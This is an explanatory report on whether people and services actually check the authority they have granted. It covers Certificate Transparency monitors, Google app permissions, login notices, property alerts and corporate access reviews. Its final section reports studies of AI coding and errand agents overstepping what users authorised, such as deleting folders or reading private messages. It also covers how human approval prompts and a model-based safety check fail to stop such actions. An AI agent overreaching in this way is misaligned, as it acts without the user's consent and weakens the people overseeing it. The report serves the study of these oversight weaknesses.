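They did this with a prototype "watcher", a program that checks monitors as a log auditor checks logs. It sends the same search to every service, pools the results and records what each service left out. It then sets aside omissions with a known explanation, such as a delay or a limit on results. For the rest, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to find features that the missing certificates had in common, and used these as clues to the underlying fault.

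| Service | Certificates missing on at least one day | Certificates never returned |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0 |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0 |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

Most of SSLMate's omissions occurred on two days, when searches for two very large domains failed. SSLMate returned an error message both times, so a user would have known to try again. Facebook's tool gave no such warning for most of its omissions, which came from a fault in how it divided long lists of results into pages. The fault dropped some certificates and repeated others. Entrust returned at most 5,000 results per search, which explained three-quarters of its omissions.

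Facebook's and Google's tools also listed many expired certificates, which the researchers filtered out. Fewer than 100 other certificates were wrongly included. Of these, 52 were for email and 42 had validity dates that Facebook's tool had misread. An owner therefore had little reason to doubt the certificates a service listed, but had no way to judge whether any were missing.

Many of the omissions were delays. Logs usually publish a certificate within minutes, but the services took longer to show it. Almost all the late certificates appeared within two days on Google and SSLMate, six days on crt.sh and 15 days on Censys. Entrust took 34 days to return 99 per cent of the new certificates that it eventually found. No service told its users how long they might have to wait. Even a two-day wait would have been too long to save the joinery's £50,000.

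The researchers identified 14 likely faults across the six services. Some occurred while a service was collecting certificates, for instance when it couldn't keep up with the busiest logs. Others occurred when a service misread something unusual in a certificate and filed it wrongly. Still others affected only the final step, when the service looked up a name and listed the matches.

Repairs were slow and sometimes partial. The researchers reported the paging fault to Facebook in December 2019, and Facebook fixed it in September 2020. But the new version stopped at 10,000 results, and for some very large domains it listed only expired certificates. Entrust never answered the researchers. Censys confirmed one fault and didn't respond about the others. The researchers found no faults in SSLMate's service. crt.sh did well in the trial, but in May 2022 it returned about 140 fewer certificates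 than the researchers expected for one large shopping site, and they found its reply unconvincing.

Google corrected another error in November 2019, but told the researchers that its tool did not meet the CT standard's definition of a monitor and should not be used for deep security analysis. That is reasonable for a free search page, but hard to reconcile with the invitation to site owners. In their 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues list the tool as suspended and the other five search services as still running.

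### Search results and alerts

Both studies tested searches rather than alerts, but most owners who watch the logs probably rely on alerts. Sun and colleagues report that only two of the six services, Facebook and SSLMate, offered both. Five other companies, including Cloudflare, offered alerts without a public search. How often the alerts fail has to be inferred from the faults in the searches.

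Only some of those faults would affect alerts. A service sends alerts by comparing each new certificate with its list of customers' domains as the certificate arrives. It doesn't have to assemble thousands of old certificates, so a limit on results or a mistake in dividing them into pages should make no difference. Facebook's alerts may therefore have been much better than its searches. But a backlog would delay alerts as well as search results, and a service that misread the name in a certificate could fail to match it to a customer.

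Alerts can also fail when searches work. A service may not send them for every type of certificate, as Cloudflare found with 1.1.1.1, or an email may go to spam. A missed alert is also harder to recover from than an incomplete search. If the service was slow to process a certificate, searching again next month may find it, but an owner who relies on alerts may never hear of it.

The best indirect evidence for alerts comes from SSLMate, which sells them through Cert Spotter. In the 2020 trial, SSLMate eventually returned every certificate, and almost all the late ones within two days, so it was evidently collecting and reading certificates correctly.

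### Comparing one service with another

The simplest remedy is to use more than one monitor, though the services tended to miss the same certificates, which reduces the benefit. For the top 1,000 sites, crt.sh missed 14.4 per cent of the known certificates and SSLMate missed 47.1 per cent. If their failures had been unrelated, the two together would have missed about 7 per cent (0.144 × 0.471). Li and colleagues' totals put the actual figure at about 12 per cent, and adding Censys cut it to about 2 per cent. The services probably miss the same certificates because very large domains are difficult for all of them. If so, small sites would gain more from a second service.

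Sun and colleagues built a watcher that automates the comparison. It checked one domain with all six services in under three minutes on a slow connection, downloading about 1.2 megabytes. At 2020 prices, an owner could have checked up to eight domains a day for free.

Their design is better suited to finding faults in monitors than to protecting an owner. It disregards most certificates that only one or two of the six services return, partly to weed out irrelevant results. But an owner would want to see a rogue certificate that most services had missed. An owner's version should therefore report any certificate that even one service finds, although no version can report one that every service has missed.

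Li and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't have this weakness. CAs would regularly issue certificates for test domains, and auditors would check whether each monitor found them. Owners already have a crude version of this test, since every routine renewal should produce an alert and a missing one means that something is broken. But this works only if somebody notices that an alert didn't arrive. It also stops working if the service filters out renewals, which is the usual way to reduce alert fatigue and which Cloudflare now does for the certificates it issues itself. Months without an alert are then normal, and the owner can't tell whether the monitor is broken.

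### Proofs of completeness

It would be better if the monitor could prove that it had left nothing out. The proofs that CT logs supply can't show this, because the logs keep entries in order of arrival, so another certificate for the same name could be anywhere in the log.

A second tree, sorted by name, would solve the problem. Suppose the log sorted its entries alphabetically before computing the hashes. The monitor could then return the joinery's two certificates, both for joinery.example, along with the entries on either side, such as joiners.example and jointly.example. The hashes would prove that these four entries were next to each other, so the tree could not contain a third certificate for joinery.example, which would have to lie between the same neighbours. If the two neighbours were next to each other, that would prove the joinery had no certificates. The owner's software could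 check either proof without trusting the monitor.

In 2014, Ryan proposed keeping one tree ordered by time and another ordered by name, according to the journal version by Li and colleagues. It also cites a design by Dahlberg and Pulls (2018) that applies the same principle to alerts, so that subscribers can verify the notices they receive about their domains. Someone still has to check that the tree ordered by name contains everything in the tree ordered by time, but a log auditor could do that automatically.

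Changing existing logs is harder. A second version of the CT standard was published in 2021, and Treitz knows of no implementation that has adopted it. A log of authority grants would be new, so its designers could sort it by principal from the start.

They would also have to decide what counts as a principal's name. Domain names are unique and follow strict rules, yet monitors still mishandled some of the less common ways of writing them. Company names are far less consistent. The joinery might appear in one grant under its registered name, in another under its trading name and in a third under the owner's name. A proof of completeness would cover only the name the owner searched for, so it would not rule out grants under the others. A log of grants would need a single identifier for each principal, and relying parties would have to reject any grant without it.

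### Receipts from a monitor that finds nothing

A proof attached to an alert doesn't help if the monitor never sends the alert. Sun and colleagues suggest adding a compact summary of all the earlier certificates to each new alert, so that customers can compare one service's record with another's, but this also depends on an alert arriving. A monitor that has stopped working, or been bribed to keep quiet, looks the same to its customers as one with nothing to report.

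Treitz treats this as a question of accountability. Earlier formal analyses of CT focused on CAs, but this one also allows for dishonest logs and monitors. Under its definition, a system is accountable only if the evidence implicates everyone whose misconduct caused the harm and no one who followed the rules. Each party therefore has to prove that it behaved correctly and collect evidence about the others.

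For a monitor, the proof could be a signed receipt. Each day, for example, the monitor could send the joinery a signed statement that it had read the log up to a certain root hash and found two certificates for joinery.example, or none. If another certificate later came to light, the joinery could use the log to prove that it was already there when the monitor signed. Together with the receipt, this would show that the monitor had failed, whether through a bug or dishonesty, and the monitor couldn't deny having signed. Without a receipt, the monitor could claim that it had sent an alert and the owner had missed it.

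Receipts would also let the owner notice when the monitor sent nothing. The owner wouldn't have to read them, because software could check that one arrived each day and raise an alarm if it didn't. The monitor would need to commit to a deadline for processing certificates, since otherwise it could always say that it hadn't reached a missing one yet. None of the six services disclosed such a deadline in 2020. Sun and colleagues recommend that every monitor publish one, preferably of less than four days, and disclose which logs it reads and any cap on its results.

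No one will notice that a receipt is false unless they find the missing certificate another way, perhaps through a second monitor or after an attack. The joinery would then have good evidence against its monitor, but its contract would determine whether it could recover any money. Free services, which small firms are most likely to use, have little reason to accept that liability.

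## Do people and firms review access they have already granted?

Even a monitor that finds every entry on time does no good if the principal ignores it. People and firms often have the chance to check who can use their accounts or act in their names, but they seldom do. In a 2021 survey, four out of five people with apps connected to their Google accounts said they rarely or never reviewed that access. In an experiment, only 22 per cent of people changed their password after being notified of a login they had not made. Large firms do review their employees' access regularly, because regulators require it, but in one case the reviewers removed just 1.2 per cent of the access they reviewed.

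These figures measure different acts. The joinery's owner could *read* a grant's terms before agreeing to them, which is the time to catch a fourth supplier buried in a consent screen. The owner could *review* a grant weeks later by asking whether the purchasing agent still needs it. Or the owner could *spot* a grant that nobody at the joinery made, such as one that a thief obtained with a stolen password. Reviewing a grant requires knowing what the business needs now, while spotting a false one requires a memory or a record of everything the business has agreed to. A log of authority grants mainly helps with spotting, but most of the available evidence is about reviewing.

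### Apps connected to Google accounts

Google lets users give outside apps access to parts of their accounts. For example, a scheduling app can read a user's calendar once the user agrees on a consent screen. Google lists these apps and what each may do on a page called "Apps with access to your account", and users can remove them there. For one person, the page works much as a log of authority grants would.

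For *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021), Balash, Wu and colleagues surveyed 432 people in March and April 2021 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. For a second survey, 214 of them installed a browser extension that read the list of apps connected to their Google accounts, so the researchers could compare what people remembered with what they had authorised. Of these, 143 had at least one connected app. The apps had held their access for an average of 285 days, and one for almost seven years.

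After giving participants a minute to explore the page, the researchers asked, "How often do you review what services have access to your Google account?" Of the 143 people with apps, 80 (56 per cent) answered "rarely", 35 (24 per cent) "never", and 26 (18 per cent) monthly or yearly. The true rate of reviewing is probably lower, because the researchers did not record how often people opened the page, and Balash and colleagues warn that people tend to overstate good habits. The sample was also young, with about two-thirds of participants under 35.

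Most people had probably never had a reason to think about the page. Alert fatigue can't explain their answers, because the typical participant had three connected apps and could have checked them in a minute or two. After seeing the page, 95 per cent agreed that it helped them understand which apps and websites were linked to their accounts.

Many had also forgotten what they had agreed to. The researchers showed each person up to three of their own apps: the newest, the oldest and one chosen at random. A third could not recall authorising at least one of them, and about half had not known that at least one could use their account data. Of 95 people who had said in the first survey that they had never connected an app, or weren't sure, 52 had connected one. Older apps don't seem to have been harder to remember. Participants recalled authorising 74 per cent of the newest apps and 81 per cent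 of the oldest, a difference that could be due to chance.

This forgetfulness makes problems harder to spot. If users often fail to recognise grants they made themselves, an unfamiliar entry is weak evidence that something is wrong. The joinery's owner would probably assume they had agreed to a strange entry in the log and forgotten it, and would usually be right. The owner would need a separate record of past decisions to tell a forgotten grant from one they never made.

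Some participants thought they had removed an app's access by deleting the app from their phone, but this did not affect the permission stored with Google. The owner of the joinery could make the same mistake by cancelling a subscription to a purchasing agent without revoking the agent's access.

### What made people want to remove an app

Showing people their apps had a large effect on what they said they would do. Participants said whether they would prefer to keep or remove each app they saw. They wanted to remove 86 of the 345 apps, or about a quarter, and 62 of the 143 people wanted to remove at least one. About half of all participants in the second survey said they would change their settings afterwards. But choosing "remove" in the survey didn't remove anything, and the researchers did not check later whether people had followed through.

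Whether participants wanted to keep an app depended most on how recently they had used it and whether they thought its access benefited them. The odds that they wanted to keep it were about six times higher if they had used it in the past month. Google's page did not show when they had last used each app, and several participants asked for that information. Adding it would be an easy way to improve reviews of old access.

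Looking only for disused grants would help less with spotting a thief. A thief who obtained a grant in the joinery's name would use it at once, so the grant would look like one of the most active and useful on the list, and the owner would leave it in place.

If Google emailed participants reminders about the page, 55 per cent would want them monthly and 37 per cent yearly. If Google required them to reapprove their apps, 59 per cent would choose to do so yearly and 29 per cent monthly. Participants may eventually ignore the reminders, since at least one Cloudflare customer stopped reading certificate alerts they had chosen to receive. Reapproval has the advantage that access would lapse if the user did nothing.

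The survey also offers some evidence about whether people read grants, though it relies on self-reports. When given a list of possible considerations, 83 per cent of those with apps agreed that they thought about an app's security before giving it access, and 78 per cent about how it would use their data. Answers in people's own words suggested less care. Of the 225 who had recalled granting access in the first survey, 31 described having considered nothing. One wrote, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all." A few assumed that Google must have approved any app that appeared on its consent screen. People might similarly take an entry in an official grant log as a sign that someone had vetted the agent.

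### Notices of logins the user did not make

A user has to remember to open Google's page, whereas a login notice arrives by email. The notice also prompts users to check whether they took the action themselves, which is how they would recognize a misissued grant. Studies of login notices are therefore better evidence of whether people would spot such grants than studies of app permissions are.

*Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Lassak and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) tested how people respond to such a notice when they don't know the study is about it. The researchers collected 72 notices from real companies and wrote a typical one, which gave the time, place and device of the login and advised readers who didn't recognise it to change their password. They then recruited Americans for what they described as a study of mental rotation, the ability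 to picture an object from another angle. Participants created an account on the study's website. Of the 252 who finished, the researchers excluded 23 for unrelated answers or a failed attention check, leaving 229.

A week after signing up, 110 participants logged in again for another test and received a notice about that login. The other 119 received a notice although they had not logged in. Their notice reported a login from California using Chrome on Windows. The researchers chose these details because an attacker would pick the ones most likely to match a random American user. Two days later, the researchers checked who had changed their password.

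Of the 119 people who were notified of a login that was not theirs, and so should have changed their password, 26 (22 per cent) did. None of the 110 who had logged in themselves did, so the notice caused no false alarms.

In the researchers' questionnaire, 94 of the 119 people who had not logged in understood that the notice was about a new login, and 46 described their account as actually or possibly compromised. So, by their own report, at least 20 people recognised the danger but did not change their password. Fewer may have recognised it at the time, because participants answered after learning what the study was about.

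Those who did nothing gave various reasons:

- 25 could not remember the notice.
- 15 described a spontaneous reaction, such as not thinking much of it.
- 14 thought the notice itself looked suspicious.
- 11 said they had logged in, although they had not.
- 8 did not understand the notice.
- 7 thought the account had little value.
- 6 were tired of such notices, and another 6 were unsure what to do.

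The people who distrusted the notice had good reason, since criminals often send fake security warnings to steal passwords. Criminals could also imitate emails from a grant log, and people would distrust those too. Companies sometimes give poor advice about spotting fakes. Markert and colleagues found that X and three other major services told readers that a padlock icon indicates a safe site, though fraudulent sites can display one too.

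The 22 per cent figure could be too low or too high a guess for authority grants. The study account protected almost nothing, and the researchers expect more people to react to a notice about an account they value. But the participants may have been unusually attentive to email, since most of the 625 people recruited never came back after the first stage, and those who finished had answered emailed invitations. They had also received only one notice from the site, containing a simple question, while the joinery's owner would have to compare several terms of a grant with a decision made weeks earlier.

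Markert and colleagues recommend that each notice include an explanation of what triggered it, such as a login from a new device. Only 21 per cent of the real notices they collected included one. An explanation could plausibly help, but the study didn't test this, since every participant received the same design. A recent security breach may also make people more careful. Among those who received the false notice, 42 per cent of the people who changed their password had suffered a breach in the past two years, compared with 32 per cent of those who didn't change it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

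Timing probably matters more for a grant log. Participants could connect the notice with the login they had just made, and the joinery's owner could do the same with an alert that arrived seconds after they approved a grant. But if software renewed the grant automatically every 90 days, each alert would arrive when the owner had done nothing, just as a false one would. The owner would then learn to ignore unexpected alerts, which are the ones that matter.

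Two-thirds of participants wanted a notice after suspicious activity, but only 9 per cent wanted one for every login. Just 3 per cent wanted none. A service that sends fewer notices has to judge which logins look risky, so users depend on that judgement as well as on their own attention.

### Free credit monitoring after a data breach

The people in the login study received their notices automatically. Many protective services start only when someone signs up, and most people never do.

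Credit monitoring services can alert people when someone has fraudulently opened a credit account in their name, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *How Useful Are Identity Theft Services?* (2017). When a thief uses stolen personal details to take out a loan or a credit card, the lender usually reports the new account to a credit bureau, and the monitoring service watches the victim's credit file for it. This is a close everyday counterpart to an AI agent wrongly being given authority in someone's name, because the victim never agreed to the account and has no reason to look for it.

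In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, disclosed data breaches that affected about 22 million people. It offered them free credit and identity monitoring, insurance and help repairing the damage. By 30 September 2018 about 3 million of them, or roughly 14 per cent, had used the services, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Those affected had a stronger reason to sign up than most people, since someone had already stolen their data.

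That figure counts people who used any part of the package, so it doesn't show how many read an alert or caught a fraud. Some people who didn't use the package may have been watching their accounts in other ways. By the end of November 2018, OPM had committed about $421 million to the services, or about $140 for each person who had used them.

It is also unclear how much the monitoring helped those who did sign up. GAO looked for studies of whether people with these services suffered less identity theft, or discovered fraud sooner, than people who checked their own accounts for free, and found none. In a separate review, GAO found that companies often offer monitoring after a breach to avoid liability or comply with state law. An operator of a grant log could likewise offer free alerts to show that it had done its duty, without caring much whether anyone used them.

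### Property alerts in England and Wales

HM Land Registry, which records who owns land in England and Wales, offers a service even closer to a monitor for a public log. Anyone can ask for a free email when certain activity affects a property. HM Land Registry's *Property Alert* explains that a person creates an account, confirms an email address and adds up to ten properties, which may belong to someone else. The risk is that a fraudster with forged documents can pose as a property's owner and try to take over the title. LandlordZONE, a news site for landlords, notes that rented homes are especially exposed because the owner lives elsewhere.

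HM Land Registry's property alert service began in 2013. Property Reporter's *HM Land Registry property alerts reach nearly 860,000* (2025) puts the total at 857,432 by mid-2025. The figure comes from Thirdfort, which sells identity and money-laundering checks to firms handling property sales and so has an interest in publicising fraud. But LandlordZONE says the data came from a Freedom of Information request, which makes it more credible than a vendor's own survey.

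HM Land Registry's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts more than 27 million registered titles. If each sign-up covers one title, the alerts protect about 3 per cent of them. The published reports are unclear about whether the sign-up total counts people or alerts, and one person can watch several properties. Even if it counted people, and each watched ten different properties, the alerts would cover less than a third of all titles. The true share is surely much closer to 3 per cent. The total also includes everyone who has ever signed up, some of whom will have sold the property or stopped using the email address.

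According to LandlordZONE, 178,086 people signed up for the service in 2022, but only a little over 100,000 did so in each of the next two years. At that rate, it would take more than a century to reach half of the titles registered today.

The alerts are free, take a few minutes to set up and protect what is usually a person's most valuable possession. Low stakes can't explain why so few people use them. Owners may not have heard of the service, or may think the fraud is too rare to worry about. Both reasons would apply at least as strongly to a small firm deciding whether to watch a grant log. A larger share of eligible people accepted OPM's offer, perhaps because they knew their data had been stolen. The two services are too different for the comparison to prove this, but it would fit the idea that people start to watch after a scare.

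HM Land Registry looks for fraud itself instead of relying only on owners. It says its counter-fraud group stopped more than £59 million worth of fraudulent applications in 2024–25 by improving detection methods, working with other agencies and encouraging the public to use Property Alert. That total covers all three measures, so the contribution of the alerts is unknown.

### How a firm reviews its employees' access

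Firms have a duty to look that private individuals don't. In a periodic access review, a firm checks whether each employee still needs the access they have. It usually takes four steps:

1. **List.** Software gathers the permissions that each person holds, such as the right to open the payroll system or approve an invoice.
2. **Reviewer.** The firm sends each part of the list to someone who should understand it, often the head of a department or the person responsible for an application.
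3. **Decision.** The reviewer marks each permission to keep or remove.
4. **Removal.** An administrator or a piece of software withdraws the permissions that the reviewer rejected.

A small firm such as a joinery could review its permissions in a few minutes. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a large organisation, hundreds of reviewers may have to examine more than 100,000 permissions. If 200 reviewers divided 100,000 permissions equally, each would have 500 decisions to make on top of their normal work.

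Rules keep firms reviewing the access they have granted. Baumer and colleagues name the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, the US health privacy law HIPAA, the Basel III international banking standards, and MaRisk, the German supervisor's rules on risk management in banks. Groll (2025), a dissertation on access control, calls reviews the de facto standard way for people to find incorrect permissions. Reviews are usually due once a year, but some firms hold them every quarter in case too few managers take part in any one review.

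### Reviewers who keep almost everything

The best-known figure comes from a real case studied in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021). The reviewers in that case removed 1.2 per cent of the permissions they examined, according to Baumer and colleagues, who also asked ten specialists in Germany how much of the access in medium-sized and large organisations was excessive. The specialists' average answer was 22.8 per cent. If that were true of the firm in the case study, its reviewers would have caught at most about one excessive permission in 19.

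That comparison needs some caution because the 22.8 per cent reflects opinions about firms in general, and six of the ten specialists were consultants who advise on this kind of work. Two of the four researchers worked for Nexis, which sells software for access reviews. The firm in the case study may also have had less to remove, perhaps because earlier reviews had already removed unneeded access, so a low removal rate does not prove that anyone approved a list without reading it.

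Still, the specialists' estimate is close to the quarter of apps that Google users wanted to remove when they saw their own lists. Those users had nothing to lose by choosing "remove". A manager who removes a permission may stop a colleague from working. Baumer and colleagues point out that people quickly notice such a mistake and blame the person who made it. If the manager wrongly keeps a permission, probably nobody will notice, and everyone who approved it before shares the blame.

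Reviewers may also be unable to tell what a permission is for. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed reviewers and found that they struggled with the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of the reviews, human errors and exceptional cases. For example, an employee covering for someone on leave may hold access that looks excessive but isn't. Permissions often have obscure names, and a reviewer who doesn't understand one will find it easier to keep it than to remove it and risk a complaint.

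Firms have tried to make reviewers think harder, with mixed results. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues that the firm had required a written note for each permission, and that one reviewer had filled every box with question marks. Another said that reminders got more people to take part in the review, but a third had seen colleagues filter out the emails. Firms often threaten to report late reviewers to their boss, but this only penalizes people for not finishing, and the fastest way to finish is to keep every permission.

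### What helped reviewers in experiments

A better display makes access reviews quicker but not necessarily more accurate. Jaferian and colleagues designed an interface called AuthzMap, which brought together information about employees, their jobs and their access history. In a study with 340 participants, reviews were more efficient with AuthzMap than with two commercial systems in five of seven scenarios. AuthzMap improved accuracy in only one scenario and reduced it in another.

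Baumer and colleagues tested whether preselecting a choice on the screen affected people's decisions. They gave 102 students in Germany a fictional marketing department with 160 permissions, half of them legitimate and half excessive, and a one-page description of what each team did. The software preselected "keep" for every permission for one group, "remove" for another, and nothing for a third. Everyone could change any preselected choice.

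| Choice selected in advance | Average time | Permissions kept (50% would be correct) | Excessive share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

Preselecting "remove" made the students remove more permissions, and they found the task less frustrating than the group with no preselected choice did. But they also removed more legitimate permissions, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Preselecting the right answer would help somewhat. Baumer and colleagues found that 17.8 per cent of the permissions kept were excessive where the software had happened to select correctly, compared with 23.8 per cent where it had selected wrongly.

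The students did strikingly well overall. The published averages imply that they removed about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions and wrongly removed about nine of the 80 legitimate ones. That is far better than the one in 19 suggested by the case study. The students had a clear description of what everyone needed, had only 160 decisions to make, and did not risk annoying colleagues. They also had good reason to expect errors, because half of the permissions were wrong. This suggests that people can review access competently when they have the right information and a manageable list, and that real reviews often lack both.

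Effort still varied. One student accepted everything and another rejected everything, in both cases matching the choice the software had made for them. Six students finished in six minutes or less, or about two seconds per decision, and were much less accurate than the rest. Students who thought they had done well usually had, so a firm could learn something about its reviewers' accuracy by asking how confident they were.

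Software can also use the few removals that reviewers make. Groll describes a method from the 2021 study by Groll and colleagues, in which software looks for permissions similar to those reviewers have rejected and recommends removing them too. Other methods search records of past use for permissions that nobody needs. Both approaches reduce people's work, but the first depends on reviewers finding some errors first, and the second would miss a stolen grant that a thief was using.

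### Access reviews and AI agents

In an access review, reviewers check whether a permission is still needed, so they may remove a wrongly issued one without anyone noticing the original error. The reviewer usually didn't make the original decision and may not know who did. A wrongly issued permission would look like any other permission with a vague purpose, and the reviewer would have the same reasons to keep it.

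Annual reviews are also too slow for the grants described earlier. The purchasing agent's 90-day grant could start and expire between two reviews. Annual reviews work better for grants that stay open for years, like the oldest Google connections.

The first step, making the list, may be the hardest for a firm with many agents. An employee who connects an agent through a consent screen like Google's creates a permission in their own account, and the firm's software may have no record of it. Facebook's security team had a similar problem when it found certificates that another team had allowed a hosting company to obtain. Even a conscientious manager can't review access that isn't on the list. A log of authority grants could supply the missing entries if banks, shops and other relying parties refused any grant that wasn't in it.

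## Do users scrutinise the authority that AI agents ask for?

People who use AI agents approve nearly everything the agents ask for. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, allow 97 per cent of its requests. When Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command among the requests, 86 per cent of testers approved it. But Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, so they read at least some of what it proposes.

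Most of this evidence is about approval prompts, where the user allows or refuses a single action while the agent is working. The joinery's owner would instead use a log of authority grants to review a short list of standing permissions some time after agreeing to them. The prompt studies are still the best evidence of how people treat an agent's authority, but their findings don't apply directly to this kind of review.

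### Approval prompts and plans in Claude Code

Claude Code writes and runs software on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, it shows the developer most commands and waits for approval before running them. Developers who tire of this can write an allow-rule, which approves a whole type of command in advance, or start a session in bypass mode, which turns off the approval prompts.

The 97 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93 per cent. Neither figure proves carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless steps such as running a test, and a developer who read every one might still approve nearly all of them. The figure for plans is more revealing, because users reject the plans that Claude Code can present before starting a job 13 times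 as often as they reject single commands.

Many users have stopped the prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost every user with such a rule has permitted practically anything.

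### Dangerous commands among the prompts

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a language model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky.

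Anthropic's figures imply that the testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent).

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

The check alone missed 116 commands. If the tester had also needed to approve each command, 110 of those would still have got through, so the human review would have stopped only six more.

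Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like alert fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous commands appeared, and people who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on.

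Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm.

Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm.

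### Danger and consent

The automated check is less reliable at judging whether the user consented. Anthropic's earlier post reports a test of the check on 52 real actions in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. The check missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

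In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap. They collected 50 working sessions from six developers and identified 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had authorised so far, such as deleting a folder in a different project. When they replayed the sessions through auto mode, it stopped six of these actions (2.1 per cent). A standing "always allow" permission stopped none, because it turns off further approval prompts.

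The researchers were presenting a rival system, ConLeash, and wrote their own definition of overstepping. They tested auto mode no later than May 2026, and Anthropic has since improved it. The result doesn't contradict the 89 per cent figure, because auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and deleting a local folder usually isn't.

Whether a grant is misissued depends on consent. A grant that lets the joinery's agent place £5,000 orders isn't dangerous in itself, and many firms would want one. A check trained to recognise dangerous commands would therefore be unlikely to stop such a grant if the joinery hadn't agreed to it, however well the check outperformed tired programmers.

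### A simulated day of errands

People without technical training face different prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions on the day of a trip. The day's stated goals required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, which the goals didn't call for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

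Yan compared three forms of control:

| Form of control | How it worked | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | The user allowed or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | A model allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | The user chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four types of action | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

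Rules written before the agent started work blocked the least overreach of the three. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review, although the gap with automated review was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

The main reason is that most of the rules only postponed the decision to a later prompt. The 35 people in this group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When the prompts came, people approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions in them, or 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for people who were asked to approve every action individually.

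The 67 per cent excludes people who chose "never", so it may partly reflect who was left. But 60 per cent of all 245 overreach actions in the group still went ahead, so this can't be the whole explanation. Yan couldn't determine why people with rules approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported feeling in control, including the one with the weakest protection.

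People were reluctant to commit themselves when setting rules on private information. Both actions of this type were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting the trip. Only ten of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Of those 23, 15 then let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages. Some had said before the task, when answering questions about similar cases, that they wouldn't. When an action that participants had said they would "never" allow came up in a prompt, they approved it 24 times out of 56.

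Some of these approvals were probably sensible. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and few users would mind that call even though the goals didn't require it. The money and messages weren't real, and people might decide differently if they were. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but found a similar result when excluding them.

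Even with these limits, people who approved each action blocked overreach far more often than Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described the actions in plain language, and more than a third of those actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many routine ones. The students who did well at reviewing employees' access had similar advantages. A real grant log might be easy to read, but nearly all its entries would be genuine.

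### What programmers say about their own care

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 people who used AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default.

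The respondents are probably less careful than these answers suggest. Li, Khabra and colleagues questioned a smaller group of 16 people before their own experiment. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" simply to stop the prompts. A third of the survey respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all much alike.

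Users do pay more attention to some requests than to others. Of the respondents, 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely when an agent asked to change or delete files or gain more privileges, and 63.6 per cent when the request was unexpected. Yet most testers approved Anthropic's planted command, which should have prompted this kind of care. Users can look harder at an unusual request only if they are already paying enough attention to notice that it is unusual.

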